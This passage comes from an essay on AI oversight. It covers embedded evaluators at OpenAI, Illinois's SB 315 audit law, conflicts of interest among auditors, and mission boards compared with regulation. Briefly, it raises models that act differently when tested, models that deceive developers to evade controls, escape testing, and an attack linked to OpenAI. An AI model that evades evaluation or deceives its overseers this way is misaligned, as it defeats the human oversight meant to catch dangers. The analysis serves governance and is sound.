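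OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how test results affect release decisions. This gives some support to the view that the pilots are a first step. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, was less hopeful. He wrote that he had watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge, nobody had a good answer.

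Even with full access, evaluators could miss problems because models may behave differently outside a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings in which researchers test a model. An evaluator can therefore give good evidence that a company has a problem, but much weaker evidence that it has none.

### The Illinois audit

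Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026. It is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 and apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI should therefore face the same audits as OpenAI and Anthropic if they cross the computing threshold.

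Each company must hire an auditor every year and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

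The audit tests compliance, which is narrower than testing safety. The law requires a company's safety framework to cover certain subjects, including the risks of using its models internally, but lets the company set the thresholds and choose the safeguards. Suppose one company promises to keep a model isolated until three outside teams have tried and failed to make it escape, while another promises only to consider the results of its own tests. If the first company uses only two teams, its auditor must report a deviation, but the second company could release a more dangerous model and pass its audit.

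#### What happens to the report

Illinois officials receive the redacted report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version, although the company must keep it for as long as it deploys a model and for five years afterwards. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general obtain the unredacted report on request, according to a summary from the California Legislature.

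Redactions must serve a permitted purpose, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and the company must describe and justify them as far as it can. But the company makes the redactions itself, so an official who suspects it has hidden an embarrassing finding may have to go to court to see the redacted text.

A bad report does not stop a release. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit by someone who was harmed, would probably cost a company more than the fine.

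#### What the law would have required at OpenAI

Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified. The attack did not kill or injure anyone or cause the $1 billion of damage that the law uses to define a catastrophe. The category for models that deceive their developer to get around controls, and so materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, could still have applied. However, OpenAI could have disputed both the deception and the size of the risk.

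The rules on employees might have helped more. Large developers must let staff who work on serious risks report dangers anonymously, tell them each month how the investigation is going, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). A quarterly report could still have come too late to prevent the attack, but it would have given directors information that managers could not leave out of a presentation.

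### Auditors who want to be hired again

The Illinois law bars a company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the auditor's pay from depending on the result. But the auditor still wants to keep the client, and the company can pay for this year's audit in full and choose a different firm next year. Suppose an auditor earns $4 million a year and expects to keep the work for ten years. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, it costs the auditor about $20 million in expected fees.

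Auditors may also have only a handful of clients. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits. A shortage would strengthen an auditor's position, but a firm with three clients would still lose about a third of its business if one left.

Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after. In 2002 the US Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors, required lead audit partners to rotate, and created a public body to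 inspect audit firms.

Illinois could have adopted stronger rules on auditor independence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not specify who inside the company must choose the auditor, require the company to rotate auditors, or define "financial interest." If that term means only owning shares, a consultancy that earns hundreds of millions of dollars alongside a developer might still qualify as its auditor.

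A stronger remedy is to stop the company from choosing or directly paying its auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

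The experiment changed several things at once, so the contribution of each is unknown. Rechecking a smoke measurement is also easier than rechecking a judgement about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that auditors are influenced by who hires them, and Illinois could copy much of the design cheaply. The state already charges large developers for the cost of running the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

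California's AB 1405 regulates auditors rather than developers. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, required auditors to enrol with the state and explain their procedures, and barred them from knowingly misrepresenting anything material in a report. These rules would make it easier to spot an incompetent auditor, but a company could still replace an honest one. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from AVERI, an organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The proposal defines four levels of assurance for AI audits, which could help readers distinguish a brief document review from a thorough inspection.

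### Whether law makes mission structures unnecessary

Governments, rather than trustees for humanity, keep aircraft and medicines safe by setting standards, inspecting companies and keeping dangerous products off the market. Rules that bind every AI developer also ease the fear that restraint only helps rivals, and voters can replace the officials who enforce them. A special duty on the board would add much less if a regulator with enough expertise could inspect a model before its developer used it and stop the developer if necessary.

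No US law in the table creates such a regulator. The laws impose only minimum duties, so a company could publish every document that Illinois requires and still lawfully decide to resume a dangerous test. They also take effect slowly. The first Illinois audit could not begin until a year after Altman's predicted date for AGI at OpenAI. Legislators also have to describe dangers in advance, whereas a director with a duty to the mission can respond to one that no statute mentions.

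OpenAI had a mission-only duty on safety in July 2026, but it did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators can strengthen a weak law, as Illinois did when it added audits to rules it had largely borrowed from California and New York. DLA Piper sees a bipartisan draft in Congress of a "Great American AI Act" as one sign that independent audits may spread. If a developer has never accepted a public mission, such laws are the only one of these safeguards that can bind it without its consent.

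Where a company has a mission body, that body and embedded evaluators could make up for each other's weaknesses. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release but has no known investigators of its own. Embedded evaluators can investigate but cannot halt anything, so OpenAI could have them send their full findings directly to the committee, before managers redact them. Anthropic's trustees could ask for the same. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have no comparable body to receive such a report, so it would have to go to a public official with the power to act on it.
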